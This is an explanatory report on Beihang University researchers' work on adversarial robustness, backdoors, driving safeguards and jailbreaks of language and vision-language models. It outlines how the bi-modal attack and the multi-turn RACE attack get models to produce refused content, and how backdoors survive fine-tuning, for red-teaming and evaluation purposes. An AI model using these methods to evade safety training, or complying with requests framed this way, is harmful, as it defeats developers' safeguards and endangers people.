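# Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu's research on adversarial robustness and jailbreaks at Beihang University

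## Who are the Beihang researchers, and what are they trying to do?

Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu are computer scientists at Beihang University, an engineering university in Beijing. They study how AI systems fail when someone attacks them. Their early work was on image-recognition models, which an attacker can fool with a printed sticker. Since 2024 they have also studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and the safety of AI agents, which act on a computer or through a robot.

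### The people

Aishan Liu is an associate professor who earned all three degrees at Beihang, ending with a doctorate in 2021 under Wei Li and Xianglong Liu. Aishan Liu's homepage also lists an internship at Tencent's AI lab and visits to Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney in 2020 and Dawn Song at Berkeley in 2021. Tao co-wrote Aishan Liu's first paper on adversarial attacks, in 2019, and is still a regular co-author.

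Xianglong Liu is the senior figure. Beihang University's staff page, *刘祥龙* (Liu's name in Chinese), lists Liu as a professor, vice dean and deputy director of a state key laboratory, a research centre designated by the Chinese government. Wei Li also supervised Xianglong Liu's doctorate, which included a stay at Columbia University under Shih-Fu Chang, according to a copy of Liu's homepage at NetAtlas, an index of websites. The public computer-science database dblp lists Liu's papers under *Xianglong Liu 0001*, with the number distinguishing namesakes. Most of those from the mid-2010s were about image search. Liu also works on model compression, which shrinks networks so that they run on cheaper hardware, and now publishes more on this than on security. Of the 23 conference papers that dblp lists for 2024, 15 are about compression and six are about attacks or robustness.

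Zonghao Ying, a doctoral student, is the first author of the main jailbreak papers. On *Elwood's website*, Ying names Tao and Xianglong Liu as advisers and describes working closely with Aishan Liu. Ying also reports winning both the team and individual categories of a Singapore red-teaming contest in November 2024. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Siyuan Liang, listed at the National University of Singapore on the 2024 and 2025 jailbreak papers, is the most regular collaborator on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. Jiakai Wang led several of the attacks that use real objects. Tao has since moved to Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore.

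The Beihang members work at the same state key laboratory, which has had two names. Aishan Liu's homepage lists the older one, the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, while Ying uses the newer one, the State Key Laboratory of Complex and Critical Software Environment.

Another Beihang team, Xingxing Wei's ROSE Vision Lab, also works on adversarial examples and robust recognition. Wei is a professor in the university's School of Artificial Intelligence and belongs to a different state key laboratory, the one for virtual reality. Xiaochun Cao, who supervised Wei's doctorate at Tianjin University, often writes with Aishan Liu and Siyuan Liang. Wei is not a co-author of anything in Aishan Liu's dblp list, though it would be easy to credit one team with the other's papers.

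### The aim

Aishan Liu wants to build learning systems that are "both intelligent and trustworthy", a broad goal that many researchers share. Beihang University's DIG Lab, which lists Xianglong Liu among its faculty, gives more concrete aims in *项目简介* ("project introduction"). It begins with the use of AI in public security, finance and national defence. The lab argues that real settings are open-ended, so models that work in the laboratory turn out to have hidden stability and safety problems. The project therefore focuses on evaluation, with standards for measuring whether a model works, is safe and is reliable, and tools that trace its decisions and locate defects.

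This is why a group that wants trustworthy AI publishes so many attacks. A successful attack is evidence of a defect, and a standard set of attacks lets researchers compare models. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) give this justification in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, where they present jailbreaks as a red-teaming strategy for assessing models. They also released their code, as did Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) for *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (RACE). Developers can use the code to rerun the attacks on their own models, but anyone else can run them too, which is the standing objection to this kind of research.

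### The terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. If a classifier correctly labels a photo x as "cat", the attacker looks for a second photo x′ that it labels as something else, while changing no pixel value by more than a small limit ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each value can go up or down by at most 8, and a person will hardly see the difference.

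Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working on adversarial examples. The usual way to raise it is adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist adversarial examples made during training. In a physical-world attack, the adversarial example is a real object or pattern that the model sees through a camera or scanner. One of the group's 2020 papers is about patches that fool automatic checkouts, which recognise goods from images. Such a patch may be plainly visible to shoppers. It is hard to make because it has to keep working when the angle or the light changes.

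How an attacker finds x′ depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate which way to nudge each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. Attackers often get around this limit by building the attack on an open model and hoping it also works on the closed one.

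Developers of a chatbot first train a language model to write, then train it to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb. The papers call this safety training "safety alignment." A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the model to answer anyway, for instance by presenting the question as research for a thriller.

Ying and colleagues separate the two kinds of attack by their goal. An adversarial example makes a model malfunction, while a jailbreak makes it give a harmful response, which it may do very competently. The mathematics is similar. For a vision-language model, which takes an image v and a text t and answers in text, they define a jailbreak as a search for an alteration A that maximises log p(y* | A(v, t)), where y* is the harmful answer. This means changing the input to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. Attacks on image classifiers do the same with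 a wrong label in place of y*. Ying and colleagues made the image half of their jailbreak with a standard method for producing adversarial images, so the group could draw on its years of work with images.

The usual score for a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack gets the forbidden result. If 30 of 50 harmful requests get a harmful answer, the rate is 60 percent. It needs to be compared with a baseline rate measured without the attack, because some models will answer some of the 50 requests anyway.

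Measuring an attack's success rate also requires deciding which answers count as harmful. Because there are hundreds of answers to mark, researchers mostly use a model judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer and returns a verdict. If a chatbot replies "Sure, here is how" and then writes three paragraphs with no real content, a lenient judge counts that as a success and a strict one does not, so two papers with different judges can report different rates for the same attack. In the bi-modal study, the judge returned a 1 or a 0, and three volunteers then checked the answers. The volunteers saw the harmful request and its category but not the altered image and text, a sensible precaution because knowing how an attack works could bias their marking. RACE also used a model judge.

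### From image recognition to agents

The publications fall into three overlapping phases. In February 2026, dblp's page for Aishan Liu listed 26 journal articles, 49 conference papers and 92 preprints. Many of the preprints later became articles or conference papers, so the counts below merge the versions of each work. These counts are rough and based mostly on titles.

The researchers began working on adversarial examples for image recognition, including physical-world attacks, in 2019 and had produced about 25 works on the subject by the end of 2023. Their targets became more serious, from checkouts in 2020 to crowd-counting cameras in 2022 and X-ray scanners that look for prohibited items in luggage in 2023. During the same period, they also worked on defences and ran large comparisons of which models resist attack best. A few papers are about other systems, such as teams of agents that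 learn by trial and error.

Backdoors and vision-language models become the main topics from about 2023. A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a model that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. A lane-detection model, for example, might work normally until a particular object appears at the roadside. Sixteen works in the list have "backdoor" or "Trojan" in the title: one each from 2022 and 2023, ten from 2024 and four from 2025. They begin with ordinary vision models and move on to models that combine images and text. Several propose ways to detect or remove backdoors rather than attacks. The count excludes a paper from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on attacking vision-language models without planting anything in them.

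The jailbreak papers start in February 2024. Nine works have "jailbreak" or "jailbreaking" in the title, and at least three of those are about defence or detection. Another five, all from 2025, cover the safety or bias of agents without using either word in the title. Some of these are about agents that browse the web, and others are about embodied agents, which plan and carry out actions through a robot or a simulated body. Aishan Liu had already published an attack on embodied agents in 2020, before the chatbot boom.

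The earlier lines of work all continued after the later ones began. The 2026 entries in Beihang University's research profile of Xianglong Liu include a method for generating physical adversarial examples in real time, an attack on image generators, and a paper on dangerous driving scenarios for autonomous vehicles. Some of Aishan Liu's work fits none of the three phases, including about eight papers on fairness and bias and a group of late-2025 papers on code-writing models. Aishan Liu's *Selected Publications* also lists a 2025 Chinese textbook on AI security, with Xianglong Liu among its co-authors.

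The author lists also show that this is a loose group. Siyuan Liang is on 15 of the 16 backdoor works and Xianglong Liu on only five, so the backdoor research is mostly a partnership between Liang and Aishan Liu. Both Lius are on four of the nine jailbreak works, and Ying is first author of all four. Xianglong Liu also has a 2025 jailbreak paper with Jiakai Wang that does not involve Aishan Liu.

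### The link with Qihoo 360

Qihoo 360 is a Chinese internet-security company that became known for its antivirus software. Its researchers began writing papers with the Beihang group in 2025 and have contributed to only part of the group's work.

The 2024 bi-modal paper has seven authors, who were at Beihang, Fudan University and the two Singapore universities, and none from 360. Ying, the two Lius and Tao published a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same month. Researchers from 360 first appear in February 2025 on RACE, which has ten authors, including Deyue Zhang, Quanchen Zou and Xiangzheng Zhang of the 360 AI Security Lab.

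After that, Zou was the 360 researcher who worked with the group regularly. dblp's *Zonghao Ying*, which runs to March 2026, lists five papers by Ying, Zou and both Lius. The first was RACE. The second was a March 2025 safety evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with Deyue Zhang again a co-author. The other three appeared between October and December 2025: SecureWebArena (a security test for web agents), VEIL (a jailbreak of video generators) and RoboSafe (a safeguard for embodied agents). These five are also the only works in Aishan Liu's list that Zou co-wrote. None of the three 360 researchers co-wrote SafeBench or AGENTSAFE, two of the group's main safety tests.

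Ying has also written four papers with researchers at 360, without either Liu. Two are about jailbreaks: Mask-GCG tests whether an attack needs all the nonsense text it adds to a request, and Sequential Comics hides a request in a series of drawings. The other two are about detecting fake news. A search for Ying's name will show these four alongside the joint papers.

Ying interned at Qihoo 360's Security Research Labs before coming to Beihang. The internship may have led to the collaboration, and Ying is an author of all five joint papers. But the timing doesn't confirm this, because Ying's first papers with the Lius had no co-author from the company.

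## What has the group found about making models robust to adversarial examples?

The Beihang group has found that training an image classifier can make it resist one kind of adversarial alteration, but the classifier often still fails on other kinds and usually becomes less accurate on ordinary photos. The group has tried to protect against more kinds of alteration with a new type of network layer, and has run large comparisons of existing architectures. Its recent work is on self-driving systems, where about half of the attacked test cases still end in an accident even with the group's 2026 defence.

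### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker and a trainer. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ B(ε) of L(f_θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an image from the data D, and y is its correct label. f_θ is the model, with weights θ. δ is the attacker's change to the pixels, and B(ε) is the set of changes within the limit ε. L is the loss, which rises as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses the δ that makes the loss largest (the part inside the brackets), and the trainer adjusts θ to make the average of that worst-case loss as small as possible (the part outside them).

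Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small steps that raise the loss and moves back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it.

Which changes the limit allows depends on the norm, the rule used to measure a change's size. The per-pixel limit described earlier uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If four grey pixels have values 120, 45, 200 and 90, moving each by 8, to 128, 37, 208 and 82, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8, an ℓ2 norm of 16 and an ℓ1 norm of 32. Moving only the first pixel, to 150, gives 30 on all three. A limit of 8 on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows only the faint change to every pixel, while a limit of 30 on the ℓ1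 norm allows only the big change to one.

This is why protection against one norm may not carry over to another. CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photos in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per image. Liu and colleagues trained models on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 out of 255 per value, then attacked them with an ℓ1 budget big enough to switch 40 values from fully dark to fully bright, which was unlike anything in the training. ResNet, a widely used image network, classified 54.2 percent of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and only 15.9 percent under the ℓ1 attack.

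### Gated batch normalization

The group's own remedy is gated batch normalization, which Aishan Liu, Shiyu Tang and others introduced in *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020). The *International Journal of Computer Vision* published it in 2023. The method changes the batch normalization layer, a common network component. An ordinary batch normalization layer subtracts the average μ of the numbers passing through it and divides by their spread σ, so that later layers get inputs on a similar scale. The researchers observed that ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations shift these statistics in different ways, so a layer that keeps a single average for all three fits none of them well.

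The new layer has several branches, each with its own μ and σ: one for clean images and one for each norm. During training the researchers know which attack produced each image, so they send it through the matching branch. All the branches feed the same network, which can then learn features that don't depend on the type of attack. Meanwhile a small sub-network, the gate, learns to tell the types apart. In use nobody labels the attacks, so the gate estimates how likely each type is and the layer blends the branches:

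output = Σₖ gₖ(z) · (z − μₖ) / σₖ

Here z is the layer's input, k runs over the branches, and gₖ(z) is the gate's estimate for branch k. If the gate puts 0.9 on ℓ1 and 0.1 on ℓ2, nine tenths of the output comes from the ℓ1 branch.

The method beat earlier multi-norm defences by large margins on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). Most of the extra computation is in training, because the method needs an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ attack on each image, while ordinary adversarial training uses only one type of attack. The gates and extra branches also add some computation every time the model runs.

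The gate is itself a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can try to fool it along with the classifier. It also has branches only for the perturbations its designers thought of, and none of them matches a printed sticker, which changes a small area drastically and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### Which architectures keep their robustness?

In the 2022 architecture study, which appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2023, Liu and colleagues tested whether some designs stay robust to new attacks without a special layer. They trained 20 architectures with the same ℓ∞ adversarial training, then scored each on test images under four attacks: PGD in each of the three norms, and AutoAttack, a stronger ℓ∞ method that combines several attacks. In the last column below, an image counts only if the model classified it correctly under all four.

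| Architecture | Main ingredient | Clean images | ℓ∞ (PGD) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | attention | 76.0 | 46.5 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | both | 77.7 | 48.3 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| ViT | attention | 78.8 | 46.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| WideResNet | convolution | 89.5 | 55.2 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| ResNet | convolution | 87.9 | 54.2 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
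| CvT | both | 73.8 | 41.4 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

These are percentages on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, while Transformers use attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another. The convolutional networks did better on clean images and on the attack used in their training, but the best Transformers did much better on attacks not used in training. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would pick WideResNet, which fails on four images in five when the attacker can choose the norm.

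Transformers generally generalised better, but CvT, which also uses attention, came last of all 20 models. Details of the design mattered a lot. When the researchers made PVTv2 split images into smaller patches, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 46.5 to 54.6 percent, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 46.1 to 24.8 percent, and it behaved much like a convolutional network. The number of weights mattered less. ViT and ResNeXt have nearly the same number, but scored 29.2 and 12.2 percent on the combined measure.

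Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by weight sparsity, meaning that most of a network's weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models could fit random labels. A family that can fit noise has more room to memorise its training attacks. For a simple linear classifier, an earlier result says that adversarial training raises this complexity by at most

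ε · Θ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where d is the number of input values, n is the number of training images, and Θ is a cap on the size of the weights as measured by the ℓp norm. With p = 2 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, the d term is about 55. With p = 1 it is exactly 1, so the size of the image stops mattering. Capping the ℓ1 norm tends to push weights towards zero, and the researchers found that attention layers had the sparsest weights in CoAtNet and convolution layers the densest. They also derived a related bound for a simplified Transformer block.

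The theory is suggestive, but the group's test gave it weak support. Forcing ResNet's weights to be sparser during training raised its robustness to the combined attacks by only about two points, while the gap to some Transformers was 10 to 20 points. Sparsity is probably either part of the explanation or a side effect of the actual cause. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photos, the gap was smaller, with ViT at 24.8 percent and ResNet at 20.1, and both networks ended up with very sparse weights. That fits the theory, though more data could have helped ResNet in other ways. The choice of architecture was still an open research question in August 2025, when *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined it together with pre-training and optimisation.

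### RobustART: a thousand architectures, no universal recipe

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) had already run a broader comparison on ImageNet in *RobustART*. It covered 49 hand-designed architectures, more than 1,200 architectures from an automated search, and 11 training techniques. They tested the models against adversarial attacks, natural noise, such as blur or unusually hard photos, and system noise, which comes from small differences in how software decodes or resizes an image.

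In RobustART, when models had the same training and similar size, convolutional networks were more robust to natural and system noise, and Transformers were more robust to attacks. Convolutional networks did better against ℓ∞ attacks in the table above, but that later study trained all of its models on ℓ∞ attacks, while most RobustART models had ordinary training. Even within RobustART, the ranking could change with the attack's strength. The Transformer DeiT was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt when the perturbation limit was 0.5/255, but less robust when it was 2/255.

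Tang and colleagues used the search-generated networks to vary one feature at a time, with 50 networks from each of three families for each feature. Making the last stage deeper improved robustness to attacks, while using larger input images reduced it. Bigger models were more robust in most families, but not among some lightweight designs made for phones.

Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks the most, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by an amount that depended heavily on the architecture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 57.8 percent, while that of ViT-B/16, a Transformer, fell only from 66.6 to 60.1. No technique helped every architecture against every kind of noise. Pre-training on a larger image collection raised ViT-B/16's score on corrupted photos from 29.9 to 50.2 but made it less robust to attacks. Data augmentation, which trains on varied copies of each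 image, usually had the same mixed effect.

Training every model the same way is fair in one sense, but it held the Transformers back. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7 percent accuracy on clean images with the shared training recipe and 75.1 percent with one designed for it. The scores also come from 2021 and 2022 models, so they don't show how current models rank. The finding most likely to last is that the results depend on which attack the tester picks.

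### What one accuracy figure misses

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021; published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2023) proposed 23 measures to replace a single accuracy score, which doesn't distinguish a model that is barely wrong from one that is 99 percent sure of the wrong label. Some of the measures assess the test itself, such as how visible the alterations are and how much of the network's internal activity the test images trigger. Others assess the model, including how confident it is in its wrong answers, how well it handles snow or blur, and how much an image has to change before the model labels it differently.

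In their clearest example, the choice of attack determined whether a defence appeared to help or hurt. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 got 0 percent right under a direct ℓ∞ attack, and an adversarially trained version got 5.5 percent. When Guo and colleagues built the attack on a different network and transferred it, the undefended model got 70.6 percent right and the trained one 26.6 percent.

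Using more measures doesn't always give a better evaluation, though. One of the 23 estimates the distance to a wrong label by moving images in random directions. On CIFAR-10 it agreed with the accuracy results, rising from 3.5 for the undefended model to 9.3 after adversarial training. On ImageNet it gave the undefended model the better score, 35.2 against 18.1, although a direct attack succeeded against that model every time. Attackers don't change images in random directions, so accuracy under a strong attack is the better guide here.

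### Do small perturbations resemble real threats?

All of these studies measure robustness to tiny digital changes, and a fair objection is that real attackers can rarely edit the pixels a camera delivers. Tang and colleagues themselves list adversarial noise as rare, and natural and system noise as frequent. The group's best response to this objection is its work on physical-world attacks.

Aishan Liu's 2019 paper on adversarial patches showed that a patch can fool a classifier while looking natural in its setting, such as on a traffic sign, which makes people less likely to remove it. In a CVPR 2023 study, Simin Li and colleagues had people rate how natural such attacks look in driving scenes and tracked their gaze. The ratings varied with the surroundings and correlated with where people looked, so claims that an attack is inconspicuous should be tested with human viewers. X-Adv, which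 the group presented at USENIX Security 2023, showed that objects placed in luggage could make an automatic detector miss prohibited items, including in real X-ray scans.

X-Adv shows that an attacker can defeat a safety-critical vision system without touching its software. It gives less support to the defences, because the architecture study and RobustART tested digital perturbations and everyday corruptions, not patches or objects in luggage. Their rankings may therefore not hold for physical attacks. The small-norm work is best read as a controlled way to compare models and a poor predictor of how they will handle a physical attack such as a sticker.

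Backdoors are a different threat, because the attacker tampers with the model before anyone uses it. Developers often download a large pre-trained vision model and adapt it to their own task. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023), Aishan Liu and colleagues found that a backdoor in the original model can survive this adaptation, even when the new task is different, such as locating objects instead of labelling whole images. Adversarial training isn't designed to remove such a backdoor, because it deals with altered inputs.

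### Driving systems

Since 2025, much of the group's robustness testing has focused on driving. MetAdv, a platform from August 2025, links a simulator to a physical vehicle so that researchers can run attacks in both. Bench2ADVLM, from the same month, tests vision-language models that drive in a closed loop, where each action changes what the model sees next, so one wrong turn can lead to more errors. The models still performed poorly in these tests.

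*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for driving models that doesn't require retraining them. A perception system identifies the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car. GuardAD then applies rules such as "if a cyclist is approaching in front, slow down or stop", combining evidence from the last four time steps to detect dangers that are still developing. If the model's planned action breaks a rule, GuardAD adds a written warning to the prompt and queries the model again.

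The researchers tested three driving models on recorded accident scenarios, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer would end in an accident. GuardAD cut the accident rate from 64.1 to 35.6 percent for DriveLM, from 89.3 to 32.5 for Dolphins and from 53.9 to 43.1 for EM-VLM4AD. GPT-4o also wrote GuardAD's warnings, which is a reason to doubt it as the only judge. With Qwen-3 as the judge, DriveLM's accident rate also dropped by a large amount, but from a higher starting rate of 81.3 percent. Simply forcing the car to slow down or stop after any violation gave an even lower accident rate of 28.7 percent, but made the model worse at the driving task.

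Three attacks raised DriveLM's accident rate to between 81 and 83 percent. With GuardAD it was between 51 and 53 percent, which is a real improvement but still far too high for a car. These numbers need checking. For all five set-ups (DriveLM alone and with each of four safeguards) and all three attacks, the attacked rate is higher than the unattacked one by a whole number of percentage points. Averages over ten runs would hardly ever all differ by whole numbers by chance. The paper's text also gives GuardAD's average reduction under attack as 23.14 points, but the reduction calculated from its table is about 31.

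In the closed-loop simulation, GuardAD raised the share of routes that DriveLM completed from 8.5 to 12.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 45.6 percent relative improvement, but the model still failed to complete almost nine routes in ten. DriveLM with GuardAD was also slow, taking 1.77 seconds per decision on a powerful server, up from 1.36 without it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in 1.77 seconds.

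The group also ran a laboratory test with a physical vehicle connected to a simulator, in which a pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane. Over 20 trials per condition, an experienced driver crashed in 35 percent, DriveLM in 65 percent and DriveLM with GuardAD in 40 percent. The two models differ by only five crashes, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers gave the models recordings of the human's drive instead of control of the vehicle, and counted a crash if a model gave no stop command in the 2.5 seconds before the collision. The test also involved no attacker, so it measures responses to sudden hazards and doesn't show how well GuardAD would work against a physical adversarial example on the road.

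## How well do the group's jailbreaks work, and what do the numbers show?

Both of the group's main jailbreaks get harmful answers out of models that usually refuse. In the categories where the vision-language model MiniGPT-4 normally refuses, the bi-modal attack raised the success rate from about 5 to 53 percent. RACE, the multi-turn attack, reached 91 percent on a set of 50 harmful requests and 67 percent on a set of 400. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because results vary with how researchers run an attack and judge the answers. Reported success rates for one of RACE's rivals against the same model range from 23 to 93 percent.

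### The bi-modal attack

Earlier attacks on vision-language models mostly altered only the image. Ying and colleagues argued that this isn't enough because the model processes image and text together, so they altered both. One altered image makes the target model more likely to comply with any request, and a language model then rewords each request, trying again when the target refuses. In the main tests, the attacker has white-box access but doesn't know the developer's hidden instructions or the training data.

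The researchers tested three open models (LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP) with requests in 13 categories. For comparison, they also ran an earlier attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which alters the image, and another by Xin Liu and colleagues, which adds a picture related to the request. On MiniGPT-4, the average success rate rose from 37.4 percent with no attack to 68.2 percent. That average combines two very different groups of categories, which the table shows separately.

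| Categories | No attack | Qi | Xin Liu | Bi-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the model mostly refused | 5.3 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 53.1 |
| Five that it mostly answered | 88.8 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| All 13 | 37.4 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 68.2 |

These are averages in percent, recalculated from the paper's result for each category. In the eight categories, which include illegal activity, malware and physical harm, the attack gained 48 points, compared with 31 overall. It also beat the better earlier attack by 33 points.

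The five are political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. Ying and colleagues attribute the high rates without an attack to weak safeguards. It is at least as likely that many of these requests aren't harmful, since answering a health question is not obviously a safety failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in another set of test requests. Of ten political requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't.

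The bi-modal image also works for any topic, while the earlier attacks need a new image for each. Ying and colleagues took images that the earlier methods had made for illegal activity or hate speech and used them across the categories. The average success rate was between 32 and 35 percent, which is lower than with no attack.

In ablations, which remove one part of the attack at a time, the attack succeeded less often without the altered image and significantly less often without the reworded text, which supports using both. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) reports a similar result for a different attack. Altering the image and text together worked best, and altering only one could work less well than the plain request on Llama and Claude models.

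*Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports more mixed results from a rerun of the bi-modal attack by researchers who had a rival attack and no reason to optimize this one. On MiniGPT-4, with different requests, the attack scored 71.1 percent, compared with 51.5 percent with no attack. The same altered inputs raised the score from 19.7 to 50.7 percent on InstructBLIP, but only from 31.0 to 32.9 percent on DeepSeek-VL.

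The rival attack scored 79.9 percent on MiniGPT-4 by altering only the image, which suggests that image-only attacks don't necessarily fall short. But rewording the requests as well raised its score to 87.4 percent, and the bi-modal attack beat the image-only one on three of the four other models.

Ying and colleagues also tried their attack on four commercial models: Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot. They sent only 50 requests, from three categories, because the services limit use. The success rate was on average 22.5 percentage points lower than when they transferred the attack from one open model to another, perhaps because the companies had added their own filters. The test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but it was too small to give a reliable estimate of how often.

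### RACE

RACE needs only black-box access. It spreads a request over several turns and frames each turn as a reasoning task that looks harmless by itself. The model produces the forbidden content by solving these tasks. Ying and colleagues tested RACE on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections. The strongest of the four rival methods was TAP (Tree of Attacks), which uses a language model to keep rewriting a request.

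| Target | AdvBench: no attack | TAP | RACE | HarmBench: no attack | TAP | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 13.8 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen | 0.0 | 66.0 | 96.0 | 14.8 | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| GLM | 10.0 | 78.0 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 62.5 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 9.7 | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 9.3 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 5.0 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
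| Average | 2.3 | 72.0 | 91.3 | 12.8 | 54.7 | 66.7 |

RACE has the highest rate in every row, but its margin varies widely. On HarmBench it beat TAP by one request out of 400 on Gemma and by two on Qwen. Most of its 12-point average lead over TAP there comes from GLM and GPT-4o. The paper's headline lead of up to 62.3 points over the baselines is measured against DeepInception, the weakest of the four methods on GPT-4o. RACE leads TAP by 23.3 points on the same model.

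The comparison omits Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn attack that gradually steers a conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, and Crescendo did best on three of the four target models. The paper cites RACE but doesn't test it, so it's unclear how RACE and Crescendo compare.

RACE also has an unusual set-up in which one copy of the target model asks the questions and another copy answers them. *MJ* (2026) groups RACE with methods that depend on larger attacker models, which doesn't fit this design well. The design makes it hard to compare targets, because a model could score low either by resisting the attack or by being bad at carrying it out. Gemma's 84 percent against GLM's 100 may therefore reflect Gemma's skill as an attacker as much as its safety training.

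RACE has three components: one picks questions that make progress towards the goal, one rehearses them, and one recovers from refusals. Removing each component lowered the success rate by up to 14, 8 and 12 percentage points respectively. These tests used the 50 AdvBench requests, so the 8-point drop is four requests. The kind of reasoning task made little difference, with all four kinds succeeding between 85 and 93 percent of the time.

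They also tested RACE against four defences. A self-reminder, which prompts the model to check that its answer is safe, cut the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, according to the paper's table. JailGuard and SmoothLLM, which both alter the input, cut it by about 12 and 9 points, and showing the model examples of refusals cut it by about 4. With the self-reminder, RACE still succeeded on 71 percent of AdvBench requests and 51 percent of HarmBench requests.

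All four defences, however, were designed for single messages, so this was a fairly easy test for a multi-turn attack. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to compare innocent and hostile readings of the user's aim, based on the whole conversation, before it answers. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent, and the model still answered 93.3 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics. RACE wasn't among the seven, and the training data included conversations from five of them, so a new attack might succeed more often.

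On reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, the preprint highlights success rates of 82 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 92 percent for DeepSeek R1. The published version's abstract doesn't mention DeepSeek and gives an average of 83.3 percent on leading commercial models, including o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The figures would agree if the average covers all three models and Gemini's rate was 76 percent.

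Ying and colleagues suggest that better reasoning can make a model less safe. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking complied with 20 percent of the plain requests (ten requests), and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2 percent (one request). These counts are small, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning. The results for o1 suggest the opposite, since it resisted the rival attacks much better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did.

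### How far can anyone trust a success rate?

Results for Chain of Attack, one of the methods that RACE outperformed, show how much these success rates can vary. In the RACE paper, it succeeded on 22.8 percent of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o. In MT-JailBench, which used 159 of the HarmBench requests, the same attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92.5 percent of the time with its original judge and a generous number of tries. When Zhang and colleagues limited the tries, the rate fell to 80.5 percent. When they kept the generous limit but counted a success only if three judges agreed, it was 49.1 percent. With both restrictions, it was 44.7 percent. The methods compared with RACE may not have been tested under the conditions they needed to do well, and RACE's own rate could change just as much under another judge.

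Allowing more tries raises the measured success rate. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A request that works 20 percent of the time therefore has a 67 percent chance of working at least once in five tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88 percent on that model, although that comparison used a different judge.

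Both Beihang attacks can try again after a refusal. The no-attack baseline in the bi-modal paper only feeds in the original request, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries rather than from the altered image or the clever wording. A fairer baseline would repeat the plain request equally often. Other groups' results have the same problem. *SEMA* (2026) points out that the published success rates for two other multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, allow three and ten tries per request, respectively.

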